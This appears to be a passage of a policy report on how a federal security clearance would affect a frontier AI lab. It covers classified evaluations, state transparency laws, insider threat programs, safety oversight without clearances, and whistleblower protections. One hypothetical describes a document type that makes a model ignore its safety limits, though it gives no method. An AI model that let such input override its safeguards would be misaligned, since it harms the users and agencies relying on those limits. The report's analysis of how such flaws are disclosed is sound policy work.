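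The government has kept the framework for these tests largely secret. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House did not plan to publish the details. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records and sued federal agencies over the secrecy, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government then released 132 pages that revealed the framework only "very partly," according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. A lab that took part could struggle to explain a government test to the public even if it was free to discuss its own results.

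Government involvement doesn't always prevent publication. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released a chemistry test developed with the same Commerce Department center, which the government had recently renamed. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models and reported that they were generally about 50 percent accurate, with the best at about 67 percent. It kept the test data private so that developers could not train their models on it. A developer can publish scores while protecting the questions if the test needs no classified information.

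### A flaw found during a classified deployment

Suppose the example lab's engineers are working at a government site and discover that a certain kind of document makes the model ignore its safety limits. The public version has the same weakness. The lab wants to fix it and warn customers, but its engineers found it while working on a classified contract, so the contract's classification guidance applies.

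When a flaw in a lab's public model appears during work for an agency, the lab should separate the flaw from the circumstances in which it appeared. The document that triggered the flaw, the agency's use of the model and the effect on a military system could all be classified, but the fact that the model mishandles documents of that general type might not be. The lab could ask the agency to approve an unclassified description that uses an invented document as its example.

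The agency might refuse if the description would help an adversary attack the agency's system before the agency could fix it. The executive order allows officials to classify "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" related to national security if the order's other conditions are met. The lab could challenge the classification, but the process has steps at 60 and 120 days, which would be too slow for a flaw that exposed the lab's customers every day.

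If the lab's commercial safety team found the same flaw through its own tests, without using any classified information, the lab could fix the flaw and describe it as its own discovery. The cleared engineers could not tell the team where to look, because doing so might disclose classified information. They also could not publicly confirm that the flaw had affected the agency. If someone leaked the classified details to the press, the lab would still have to protect them until the agency told it otherwise.

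Flaws that AI finds in other software create a similar problem. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a test. Its source was an anonymous official, and the National Security Agency and Anthropic declined to comment. If commercial software had the same vulnerability, a public warning would help the companies that use it but might also show an adversary how to attack the government.

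The June 2026 order could provide a route for such warnings. It directs agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to validate software vulnerabilities and coordinate fixes. Users could then get a fix without a public explanation of how someone found the problem. The order does not say that the clearinghouse will handle flaws in AI models themselves.

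### A system card and the state transparency laws

A lab publishes a system card with a model to describe the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The example lab decides what to include about its own unclassified tests, but it needs approval to publish anything from a classified contract, including an unclassified summary.

State law may require the lab to publish some of this information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of those risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

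Neither SB 53 nor New York's law requires a lab to publish classified information. SB 53 allows redactions needed to protect national security, trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, or to comply with federal law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. New York's law lets a developer withhold information that federal law requires it to keep secret.

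SB 53 requires a developer to keep the unredacted information for five years, but the federal rule normally lets a company keep classified material for only two years after a contract ends. The example lab could not keep any classified version of its system card at its offices. The simplest solution would be to write the card without classified information from the start and leave any classified addendum with the agency. The lab could mention in the card that it had left out a government test, if the agency agreed.

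The lab would have a harder problem if a classified test contradicted its public conclusions. For example, the lab's own tests might suggest that a model could not help with a biological attack, while a classified test showed that it could. The lab could not reveal the classified result, and publishing its own conclusion might violate SB 53, a state law that prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It could drop the conclusion, strengthen the model's safeguards or delay the release. Executives without the right clearances would need an unclassified warning before they could make that choice.

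The two states also require developers to report certain serious safety incidents to state authorities, usually within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A lab could not include classified details in these reports without federal permission. If an incident occurred during a classified deployment, the lab and the agency would need to agree quickly on an unclassified account, or state officials might learn little about what had happened.

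### What secrecy did to later inventions

The economist Daniel Gross studied a much broader form of secrecy in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. The orders were most common in advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of them at once when the war ended, so Gross could examine how temporary secrecy had affected companies and later inventions.

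He found that the orders seemed to keep sensitive technology out of public view. They also made it harder for companies to sell their inventions and for others to build on them. Companies shifted their patenting away from the types of technology that had received secrecy orders, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended.

The study is useful evidence that secrecy can change which subjects companies work on, but its results cannot be used to estimate the size of a facility clearance's effects. A wartime order could cover an entire private invention, whereas a clearance does not restrict a lab's independent commercial research. Frontier labs also keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so government restrictions might remove only a small part of what they would otherwise publish.

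The wartime comparison applies most closely to research that overlaps with a classified contract. At a cleared lab, a researcher who studied nuclear or biological misuse might face months of review before publishing, while a colleague who worked on coding tools would face none. If researchers responded as the wartime companies did, some would choose other subjects, and the lab would publish less about the dangers the classified tests were meant to measure.

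## How would clearance change work inside the lab?

A facility clearance would leave most of a lab's staff, code and meetings unchanged if the classified work stayed in separate rooms and on separate computers. It would most affect people who supervise that work without taking part in it, such as safety researchers and directors. They could be responsible for a classified deployment without being able to see how it was going.

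### Rooms, safes and computers

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company with safeguarding approval can keep classified material in a government-approved security container, a vault, or an open storage area. The rule still defines an older term, "closed area", as a space that protects material too large or awkward for a safe. A lab that wanted to run a model on Secret data at its own office would probably need a secure room, because a rack of AI servers does not fit in a safe. If the room had a raised floor or false ceiling, as many server rooms do, the lab would need procedures to ensure that nobody could get in that way.

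If the lab used an alarm for extra protection, DCSA would have to approve it before installation. Staff with Secret clearances would have to monitor the alarm, and a cleared team would have to respond if it did not reset and there was visible damage.

The lab would also have to check at the end of each day that everything was locked away. It would have to post notices at most entrances warning that it might inspect people's belongings. It could do this only in buildings or areas where classified work took place, so putting the secure room in a separate building would spare most researchers from bag searches.

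Top Secret material requires more bookkeeping. Unless DCSA directs otherwise, the company must keep an annual inventory, number each item and have two authorized people destroy anything it no longer needs. Items stored electronically on an authorized system do not need individual numbers.

Before DCSA authorizes a classified computer system, the company assesses the risks, then chooses and tests security controls, which it keeps monitoring after approval. Unless the contract sets a different standard, the starting point is moderate protection for confidentiality but low protection for integrity (preventing unauthorized changes) and availability. This default could suit an archive of reports better than an AI model, because someone who secretly altered the model's weights could change its behavior without leaking anything. A lab should therefore consider asking for stronger integrity controls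 in the contract.

Changes that affect a system's security may require a new authorization. If a lab updates its public model every few weeks, the classified copy might fall several versions behind, including on safety fixes.

### Need to know among cleared colleagues

Even cleared colleagues on the same contract cannot see all of each other's classified work. Suppose 12 of the example lab's 20 cleared engineers test how the model summarizes Secret logistics reports, and the other eight test it on satellite images. An engineer in one group, however senior, could read the other group's results only if their work required it.

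Need to know also applies to visitors. The host company checks a visitor's identity and clearance, and the person who will disclose classified information decides whether the visitor needs it. The company must keep classified information from uncleared visitors, but sections 117.15 and 117.16 contain no general procedure for escorting them. In practice, if an uncleared technician came to repair a server, a cleared employee would have to remove any classified information from the screens and stay with the technician.

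The lab also cannot pass one agency's classified information to another agency without specific permission. If its engineers found a dangerous flaw while working for one agency, they might need that agency's approval before warning a second agency that used the same model.

### What a lab avoids by working elsewhere

If the example lab's engineers see classified information only at a government site, the lab avoids most of the physical and technical requirements but must still meet the requirements for its people.

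| Requirement | Classified work at the lab's office | Classified work only at a government site |
|---|---|---|
| Safes, vaults and secure rooms | The lab provides them | The host provides them |
| Authorized computers | The lab provides them | The host provides them |
| Inspections at entrances | The lab's procedures | The host's procedures |
| Clearances, training and reporting | The lab's duty | The lab's duty |
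| Insider threat program | The lab's duty | The lab's duty |

In return, the engineers must travel, depend on the host's computers and leave their classified notes behind. They cannot bring in an uncleared colleague when they need help.

The mobile secure rooms announced in September 2026 could reduce the travel. They may go to military bases and to sites that serve industry, according to Mondaq, and the Department of Defense also envisions some fixed facilities. The announcement included no timetable for deploying the mobile rooms and few details about their locations, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Launches Network of 50 Mobile SCIFs for Defense Suppliers*, so a lab could not yet plan a contract around them. Even if a room were parked at the lab, the lab's uncleared safety staff could not enter it.

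### What the insider threat program collects

Every cleared company must have a program to detect employees who might use their access to harm national security. This requirement took effect in May 2016, and DCSA's *Insider Threat* page describes it as a response to the 2013 shooting at the Washington Navy Yard. Section 117.7(d) of the rule requires companies to "gather, integrate, and report relevant and available information" that may indicate such a threat. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026), which explains the regulation but does not share its force of law, says companies must also have written procedures.

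Section 117.7(d) does not list the records a company must collect. Under the government's policy for its own agencies, in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), agencies combine information from security, counterintelligence, information technology and human resources. Companies seem to have more discretion than agencies do. The law firm Steptoe, writing about an earlier version of the requirement, advised companies to define which data they would collect about cleared staff and what would trigger a review.

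At the example lab, the security office might know that an engineer failed to report a foreign trip. The cybersecurity team might have seen the same engineer download an unusual number of files, and human resources might have a record of the engineer's recent pay dispute. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, but the program exists so that one person can consider them together.

Only cleared personnel are insiders under the rule, so the program covers the lab's 20 cleared engineers and its cleared officials, but not the rest of its 3,000 employees. Relevant information about the people it covers can also come from unclassified systems.

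### Which monitoring is the company's choice

The company's security program must address user monitoring on classified systems. Users of these systems must accept monitoring, and the company or the government can use the results against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. The rule does not expressly require a company to monitor unclassified chat, code or model access.

| Practice | Status under the rule |
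|---|---|
| Monitoring activity on a classified system | Required |
| Gathering relevant information the lab already has about cleared staff | Required |
| Reading cleared staff's unclassified chat continuously | Company choice |
| Monitoring uncleared staff's chat, code or model access | Company choice |

If the lab's ordinary security logs showed a cleared engineer copying the weights of an unclassified model in bulk, that information would already be "available" to the lab, which should consider it in the insider threat program. If an uncleared researcher did the same, the lab would have good reason to investigate, but the program would not require it to. DCSA expects companies to be able to gather relevant information "across a contractor facility", but that does not make uncleared employees insiders under the program.

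A lab might still extend the program to everyone, because chat logs of cleared employees include messages from uncleared colleagues, and one monitoring tool for the whole company could be simpler than a separate one for 20 people. Steptoe suggested that companies consider using their programs to meet wider cybersecurity requirements. A lab that extended the program should tell its staff that this was its own choice, because the clearance would not be the reason it was monitoring a commercial researcher's messages.

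The rule contains some privacy protections. Companies must train program staff in privacy and civil liberties, limit access to the automated monitoring logs to specially authorized users, and use banners and agreements to inform people of their rights. The sections on the program do not set a general time limit for keeping the records or list private matters that the company must ignore. Ordinary privacy and employment law also applies. In California, for example, large employers must tell employees what personal information they collect.

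A badly designed program could discourage employees from raising safety concerns. Guidance for agencies from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, says human resources records are especially important because "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. It also warns that using these records could raise significant privacy concerns.

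A safety researcher who repeatedly argued against a deployment could look disgruntled to someone reading only the personnel file. Section 117.7(d) does not make disagreement with a company's decisions a sign of an insider threat. The lab could state this in its written procedures and require a lawyer to review any case based mainly on an employee's objections. This would take little effort, although the review could delay action against a critic who was also a real threat.

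### A safety team without clearances

Suppose an agency wants to deploy the example lab's model on a Secret network, and the lab's own policy requires its safety team to approve every deployment. The team has 12 researchers, none of them cleared. (This number is invented, like the lab's other figures.)

The researchers could test the model's general behavior, but they might not be allowed to know which documents it would read, which tools it could operate or who would act on its answers. The same model could be fairly safe when summarizing repair manuals and dangerous when recommending military targets, so researchers who didn't know the use would be approving only the model, not its deployment.

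The best remedy is to get clearances for some of the team. OpenAI says the safety researchers in its classified work will help improve the systems over time, but it does not say whether they can stop a deployment. The example lab should ask the agency to list safety evaluation as a task in the contract. Otherwise, the agency could conclude that the researchers have no need to know.

If the lab sought clearances for three US citizens on the team, they would wait more than six months on average. Once cleared, they could not discuss the classified evidence with the other nine, so the lab would lose much of the criticism that helps a safety team find its mistakes. If one of the three resigned, the lab would lose a third of its capacity to review the deployment until a replacement received clearance.

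A cleared engineer could instead write an unclassified summary for the whole team, explaining, for example, that the model can search documents but cannot send messages, and that a person checks every answer. This would be faster, but the researchers could not verify the summary or get answers to questions that touched on classified details. The engineer who built the system might also overlook its weaknesses.

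The team could also test a mock deployment with invented documents and the same kinds of tools, if the agency agreed that those facts were unclassified. All 12 researchers could take part. The test would miss any failure that depended on the real data, such as the model misreading an unusual code in military reports.

These remedies work better together. The full team could test the mock deployment while the cleared researchers checked whether it resembled the real one. The lab would also need to decide in advance what happens if the cleared researchers object but cannot explain why. If they could block the deployment without disclosing their classified reasons, their access would be valuable, but the lab's uncleared managers might have to give up a large contract without knowing why.

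### Directors who cannot see the evidence

The example lab's two foreign directors remain responsible for overseeing the company even though the board has excluded them from classified information. They can still review the contract's cost, the lab's public commitments and any unclassified report on the work. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on information from officers and board committees, so exclusion does not by itself prevent them from doing their job.

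The wording of the exclusion could also cause a problem when the full board votes on whether to halt a classified deployment. The board must affirm that an excluded director does not hold a position that could "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices" in performing classified contracts, but the provision does not explain how this applies to such a vote. The lab should settle that question with DCSA before a crisis.

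A committee of cleared directors could examine the evidence on behalf of the board. If DCSA required a security control agreement because of the sovereign fund's rights, the board's security committee would normally consist of outside directors and the company's cleared officers who sit on the board. The outside directors would have to be US citizens living in the United States, with no previous involvement with the lab or the fund. The facility security officer would advise the committee, and the committee's chair would have to approve any replacement.

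The rule requires the committee to protect classified information, not to judge whether an AI model is safe. The lab would need to assign safety judgments to it separately and find members who could make them. Finding them could be difficult because the ban on previous involvement would prevent the lab's former researchers and advisers, who might understand its models best, from becoming new outside directors.

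Suppose three cleared directors learn that the model has given military analysts dangerously wrong answers. If the full board must approve any suspension, the other directors might see only an unclassified statement that the model is unreliable in an important use. They would have to trust their colleagues or risk leaving the model in use.

The board could avoid this by authorizing the committee to suspend a classified deployment on its own. The response would be faster, but three people would have a power that the rest of the board could not properly supervise. The board could limit that power by making any suspension temporary or, if the agency agreed that the information was unclassified, by requiring the committee to report how often it had reviewed the deployment.

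### Shared code

Many software companies keep most of their code in a shared system where engineers can copy and improve each other's work. For a classified project, the example lab would copy the necessary code onto the classified system. Unclassified improvements could move into that copy after security checks, but changes made on the classified system could not return to the shared code until someone confirmed that they revealed nothing classified.

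Over time, the two versions would diverge. A commercial engineer might spend a week fixing a fault that a cleared colleague had already fixed, and the colleague might be unable to say so. The lab could reduce this duplication by developing as much as possible on the unclassified side and adding only the agency's data and settings on the classified side. It would then need invented data for testing, and some faults would appear only after the code reached the classified system.

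Moving information between separate systems can be slow. In one military satellite program, companies and government offices had exchanged classified engineering data by disc, courier and secure mail. According to MeriTalk's *SSC’s Project Enigma Replaces ‘Sneakernet’ for Classified Collaboration*, an official said a shared classified platform had cut transfers from weeks to minutes. Six companies were using it and two more were joining. The time savings are an estimate from people involved in the project. The platform also solves only part of a lab's problem, because it connects cleared organizations to each other but doesn't connect a classified project to a lab's open research network.

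### Incident reviews and staff debate

After a serious failure, engineers often write an account of what happened and let colleagues across the company comment. If the model failed in classified use, the full account would have to stay on an authorized system, and even some of the 20 cleared engineers might not be allowed to read it.

The lab could give everyone else an unclassified version, as it might for a public warning, but the commercial team might need the classified document's exact wording to reproduce the failure. If a large internal seminar on the classified version counted as a "classified meeting", a government agency would also have to authorize it and approve the attendees.

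Staff could still debate whether the lab should do military work. They could usually know that a contract existed and its general purpose, and they could discuss the lab's public limits on how customers may use its models. But they could not use classified facts to argue that the agency was exceeding those limits. Cleared colleagues who had seen those facts could not confirm or correct what others said, so they might contribute less to the debate than staff who knew less.

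Executives could help by giving all staff an unclassified description of the contract, including the uses it forbids and who can stop the work. They could also tell staff how many safety reviews had been done, but the agency might not allow it, and a number without explanation could cause more suspicion than it removed.

### Organizations that already do both

Google's experience with Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, shows how much internal openness can matter. In 2018, information about Google's role spread on an internal mailing list. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. According to a Bloomberg report that year, a group of Google engineers had also refused to build an "air gap", a separation from outside networks that would have helped the company win sensitive military work.

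Google later offered an air-gapped cloud system, and in 2026 it agreed to supply AI for classified networks, so the 2018 protest changed one contract but did not keep the company out of classified business permanently. A clearance alone would not have prevented the protest, because employees could still have objected to the contract's general purpose. But if the details had been classified, they would have had a harder time challenging the company's description of the work.

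Cloud companies show that open and classified work can coexist on a large scale. Amazon Web Services runs separate cloud regions for Secret and Top Secret data while most of its business remains commercial. Separation would probably be harder for a frontier lab, because its safety team needs to know how people use the model, whereas a cloud company can often provide reliable computers without knowing what its customers do with them.

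The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) keeps its classified defense research at Lincoln Laboratory, away from the main campus. In 2002 a faculty committee recommended that MIT allow no classified research on campus and that no student need a clearance for thesis work. This separation protects open research on campus, but colleagues there cannot examine the classified work. An AI lab that moved its government work to a subsidiary would face a similar tradeoff.

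These examples show that separation is practical, but not how it affects the quality of safety decisions, which is the most important question for a frontier lab.

### What labs already restrict

Frontier labs already keep many secrets from their own employees. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited which staff could learn about certain projects, kept some of its technology on computers isolated from other networks and added fingerprint checks to some rooms. The company was worried about foreign spying and about competitors copying its models. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how quickly data could leave its systems and a requirement that two people authorize access to model weights.

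A researcher at a cleared lab who cannot see another team's model may therefore be facing a commercial restriction that existed before the clearance. The company can lift its own restrictions, so the example lab's chief executive could let the whole safety team examine a secret commercial project the same day. But the chief executive could not give an uncleared researcher access to a classified project, however urgent the problem was.

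## Could cleared employees still warn outsiders about AI dangers?

A cleared employee can warn the public about AI dangers as long as the warning contains no classified information. If the danger itself is classified, the employee can report it only to people authorized to receive it, such as an inspector general. The law protects employees much better when they report to officials than when they talk to the press. An employee who loses a clearance will find it hard to contest the loss in court.

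### What the employee signs

Before seeing classified information, an employee signs ODNI's *Standard Form 312* (2013), a nondisclosure agreement with the US government. The employer is not a party to it. When the current version appeared that year, nearly 5 million people held clearances and had to sign the form, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*.

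Under ODNI's definition, Standard Form 312 covers classified information "marked or unmarked", including classified information the employee hears in conversation. It also covers unclassified information that meets the standards for classification while an official is deciding whether to classify it. It does not cover everything the employee knows about the employer. Suppose a cleared engineer at the example lab learns that managers cut short an unclassified safety test to meet a launch date. The lab's own confidentiality agreement may forbid the engineer from telling outsiders, but Standard Form 312 does not.

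The obligations last for life, even after an employee leaves the lab and loses access, unless the government releases the employee in writing. The employee must also return classified material on request, and keeping it may be a crime.

An employee who breaks the agreement can lose the clearance and the job. The government can ask a court to block a disclosure and can claim any money the employee earns from it. It can also prosecute the employee. Under 18 U.S.C. 793, the part of the Espionage Act that prosecutors most often use against leakers, each count carries up to 10 years in prison.

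Employees who are unsure whether something is classified must check with an authorized official before disclosing it. This requirement could affect an AI researcher's unclassified speech more than the criminal penalties do. An engineer who tests the same model in commercial and classified settings may not remember where an insight came from, and asking an official takes time and draws attention.

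The form also has a clause, added in 2013, that preserves existing whistleblower rights. According to ODNI, it covers communications with Congress and reports to an inspector general about lawbreaking, gross waste, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The laws that establish those rights override the form. However, the clause creates no new rights, so an employee who suffers retaliation still needs a statute that covers the case.

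### When the government reviews an employee's writing

The separate agreement for sensitive compartmented information requires employees to submit their writing for government review, which Standard Form 312 does not. The requirement covers anything that contains or purports to contain such information, or that describes activities related to it, and the agency is supposed to answer within 30 working days. Special access programs have similar agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have both recruited for work with compartmented information, so some of their staff have presumably agreed to this review.

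The leading case on these agreements is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval, but published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. For the purposes of the case, the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. The Supreme Court still held that Snepp had breached his duty to the CIA and had to give the government all his profits from the book.

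Under the decision, an employee who skips a required review can be punished even if they published nothing secret. The decision does not require review for people who never agreed to it. Snepp's promise covered any information about the CIA, so it was much broader than Standard Form 312. An engineer with only a Secret clearance who wrote an article about the lab's commercial safety practices would not be in Snepp's position.

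### Where an employee can report a danger

Federal agencies run hotlines for contractors' employees to report security problems. Section 117.7(j) of the Code of Federal Regulations encourages employees to use company channels first but lets them call a hotline when they think it necessary. The company must tell all its employees about the hotlines. The hotlines are better suited to a report that a colleague took home a classified printout than to a warning about an AI model. Employees also cannot describe classified details over an ordinary phone line.

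An inspector general, who investigates misconduct within an agency and its contracts, is usually the best recipient for a classified concern. Inspectors general have cleared investigators, and the Department of Defense's inspector general accepts complaints on classified networks. The example lab cannot store classified material, so its engineers would have to write a classified complaint at the government site.

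The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out a separate procedure for intelligence work. Contractors' staff can report an "urgent concern", such as a serious problem in an intelligence activity that involves classified information. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

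The definition of an urgent concern excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An engineer who reported that a model had repeatedly mistaken hospitals for military sites would have a strong case that this was an urgent concern, but an objection to any use of AI in selecting targets would probably not qualify.

An employee can also go to Congress. Members of Congress do not need personnel clearances, but their staff do, so sending classified details to a member's ordinary office would be dangerous. A committee with cleared staff and secure rooms is safer. The executive branch has long claimed the power to control how classified information reaches Congress, and an employee who acts on a different view of the law takes a personal risk.

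In November 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that could make contact with Congress harder. It requires contractors to tell the White House and their contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch, and to withhold anything officials consider privileged. According to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026), the order does not address employees or change the laws that protect them. The order sets no deadline for its implementing guidance.

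The order could still affect a whistleblower indirectly. If an engineer reported a problem to a congressional committee and the committee asked the lab for documents, the lab would have to alert the White House. Officials might then work out who had reported the problem. A lab that disobeyed the order could lose contracts, according to the National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026). In FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, pointed out that whistleblower law does not protect a company that answers Congress, and called the order "clearly unconstitutional". Courts may have to decide whether it is constitutional.

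### Retaliation by the employer

Under 10 U.S.C. 4701, a defense contractor cannot dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an employee for certain reports. The employee must reasonably believe that the reported information is evidence of serious misconduct involving a defense contract, or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Under 41 U.S.C. 4712, employees of contractors to most civilian agencies have similar protection.

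Section 4701 applies to all of a contractor's employees, including those without clearances. This suggests that a lab's first defense contract could give its whole safety team a federal protection it previously lacked. The section also covers warnings about public danger even when no law has been broken, which matters because many AI risks involve conduct that is still legal.

The employee must choose an approved recipient, such as a member of Congress, an inspector general, GAO, a law enforcement agency, an official who manages the contract, or a company manager responsible for investigating misconduct. Journalists are not approved recipients. An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the inspector general and can sue in federal court if the department denies relief or takes more than 210 days.

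Section 4701 does not apply to the intelligence agencies. It also excludes reports by their contractors' employees about intelligence activities or anything they discovered while working for those agencies. Several intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, are part of the Department of Defense, so an engineer who thinks of a project as ordinary defense work could still fall within the exception. Another statute, 50 U.S.C. 3234, prohibits retaliation against contractors' employees in intelligence work, but it relies on procedures within the executive branch and does not give them the same right to sue as section 4701.

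Congress has been trying to close another gap in Section 4701, which generally prohibits a reprisal that a defense official requests but makes an exception when the official gives an order the company has no discretion to refuse. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill to protect contractors' employees "when a Federal employee orders a reprisal" (Congressional Record, 2026). The House unanimously passed its own version on July 20 (National Whistleblower Center, 2026), which does not cover intelligence contractors (FEDmanager, *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*). The Senate bill was on the House schedule for November 30 (Newsroom America), but it is not known to have become law.

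### Retaliation through the clearance

Losing a clearance can end an engineer's job even if nobody formally fires the engineer for speaking out. The Supreme Court made this loss hard to contest in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance, partly because of past criminal convictions. The Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the denial. The board could check only matters such as whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures.

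The Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about what someone might do, and that the executive branch is better placed than outsiders to make it. It concluded that judges should not review these decisions unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. Lower courts have applied *Egan* well beyond federal employees. In *Beattie v. Boeing* (1994), an appeals court used it to reject a challenge by a defense contractor's employee.

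Losing a clearance could help an employer get rid of a critic. If the government revoked an engineer's clearance, the lab could dismiss the engineer for lacking a qualification the contract required. A court could ask whether the contract required a clearance, but probably not whether the revocation was justified. Judges have been more willing to hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency ignored its own procedures.

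Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama issued in 2012, prohibited officials from using security clearances to punish employees for protected reports. Congress put a similar ban into 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) in 2014 and extended it to contractors' employees in 2018. An employee has 90 days to appeal to the agency and can then ask the inspector general of the intelligence community for an outside review.

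To win, the employee must show that the report contributed to the loss of the clearance. The agency can answer that it would have made the same decision anyway, and reviewers must give "utmost deference" to its assessment of the security threat. A successful employee can receive back pay and up to $300,000 in damages, but the statute does not create a right to sue over the merits of a clearance decision. It also protects only lawful reports to specified officials, so a public statement would not be protected.

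### Could a lab report a dissenter as a security risk?

A cleared lab must report adverse information about its cleared employees. A hostile manager could try to use this duty against an engineer who keeps objecting to a deployment, by reporting the engineer as unreliable or unwilling to follow rules. DCSA would have to consider the report, and the engineer could lose access during the inquiry.

Several rules make it harder for a lab to retaliate against a cleared employee by reporting them to the government. None of the 13 guidelines for judging clearances treats disagreement with an employer as a security concern, and companies cannot report rumors. Reporting an employee to punish a protected disclosure could also count as discrimination under section 4701.

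Courts have allowed lawsuits over false reports only in narrow circumstances. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), an appeals court allowed an FBI employee to pursue a discrimination claim only if colleagues outside the security office had knowingly passed on false information for a discriminatory or retaliatory reason. An engineer at a lab might make a similar argument but would have to prove the motive. The argument would not help if the report was true but selective. For example, a manager could overlook late travel reports from the rest of the team and report only the critic's.

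If the example lab had a lawyer review any insider threat case that was based on an employee's objections, the lawyer could also check whether the lab had reported other people for the same conduct. The lab could not let the lawyer withhold information that the rule requires the lab to report.

### Protections written for AI companies

California's SB 53 also prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. An employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The largest developers must have an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

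The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who noticed a danger might not qualify. Late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly when they report violations of the law.

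SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. A researcher who warned about a lawful military deployment could therefore lack the law's whistleblower protection, even if the warning contained nothing classified.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people, including former employees and independent contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with sponsors from both parties on May 15, 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025)). He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower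 Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Chuck Grassley argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI employees from going to the government. His office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had backed the bill. The bill would protect reports made internally or to Congress, the attorney general, regulators or law enforcement, and employers could not enforce a nondisclosure agreement against someone who made one. It covers reports of weak security that could let foreign entities steal AI technology, which could include reports about poorly protected model weights, which DCSA does not normally inspect.

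In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to strengthen it. The bill does not protect employees who report violations of state AI laws, or those who make public disclosures, even after official channels have failed. It covers dangers to public safety or national security only when the company has failed to respond appropriately. They argue that an employer could point to almost any response, however superficial, and claim that the employee had no protection.

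Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill appears to authorize anyone to disclose classified information. Both deal with how employers treat employees, and a state law could not override federal secrecy rules. The federal bill would let an engineer report a danger to national security, but the engineer would still have to send any classified details to someone authorized to receive them.

Other federal proposals could change employees' protections. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from Jay Obernolte's office, has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Its sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one of these bills would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's, with federal rules. It is unclear whether SB 53's protection for employees would survive.

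### Four disclosures by one researcher

Suppose a cleared safety researcher at the example lab works in California and has two concerns. The researcher found in unclassified tests that the lab's public model can help a beginner plan a biological attack. The lab's model has also mistaken civilian trucks for missile launchers in a classified deployment for a defense agency outside the intelligence community. The table assumes that SB 53 covers both the lab and the researcher.

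| Disclosure | Does Standard Form 312 allow it? | Protection against retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified concern to a reporter | Yes | Little |
| Unclassified concern to the California attorney general | Yes | SB 53, if the danger meets its definition |
| Classified failure to the Defense inspector general | Yes, through a secure channel | Section 4701 and section 3341(j) |
| Classified failure to the press | No | None |

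Telling the reporter about the biological tests would not break the researcher's agreement with the government. The lab could still dismiss the researcher for breaching its confidentiality policy, and neither SB 53 nor section 4701 lists journalists as recipients of protected disclosures. The First Amendment limits retaliation by the government, not by a private employer. The disclosure might also count against the researcher's clearance if it revealed the lab's proprietary information.

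The lab could not lawfully retaliate against the researcher for taking the same evidence to the attorney general, provided the researcher had reasonable cause to believe the danger was specific, substantial and catastrophic in scale. The researcher should leave out anything learned in the classified deployment, even if it would make the case more convincing.

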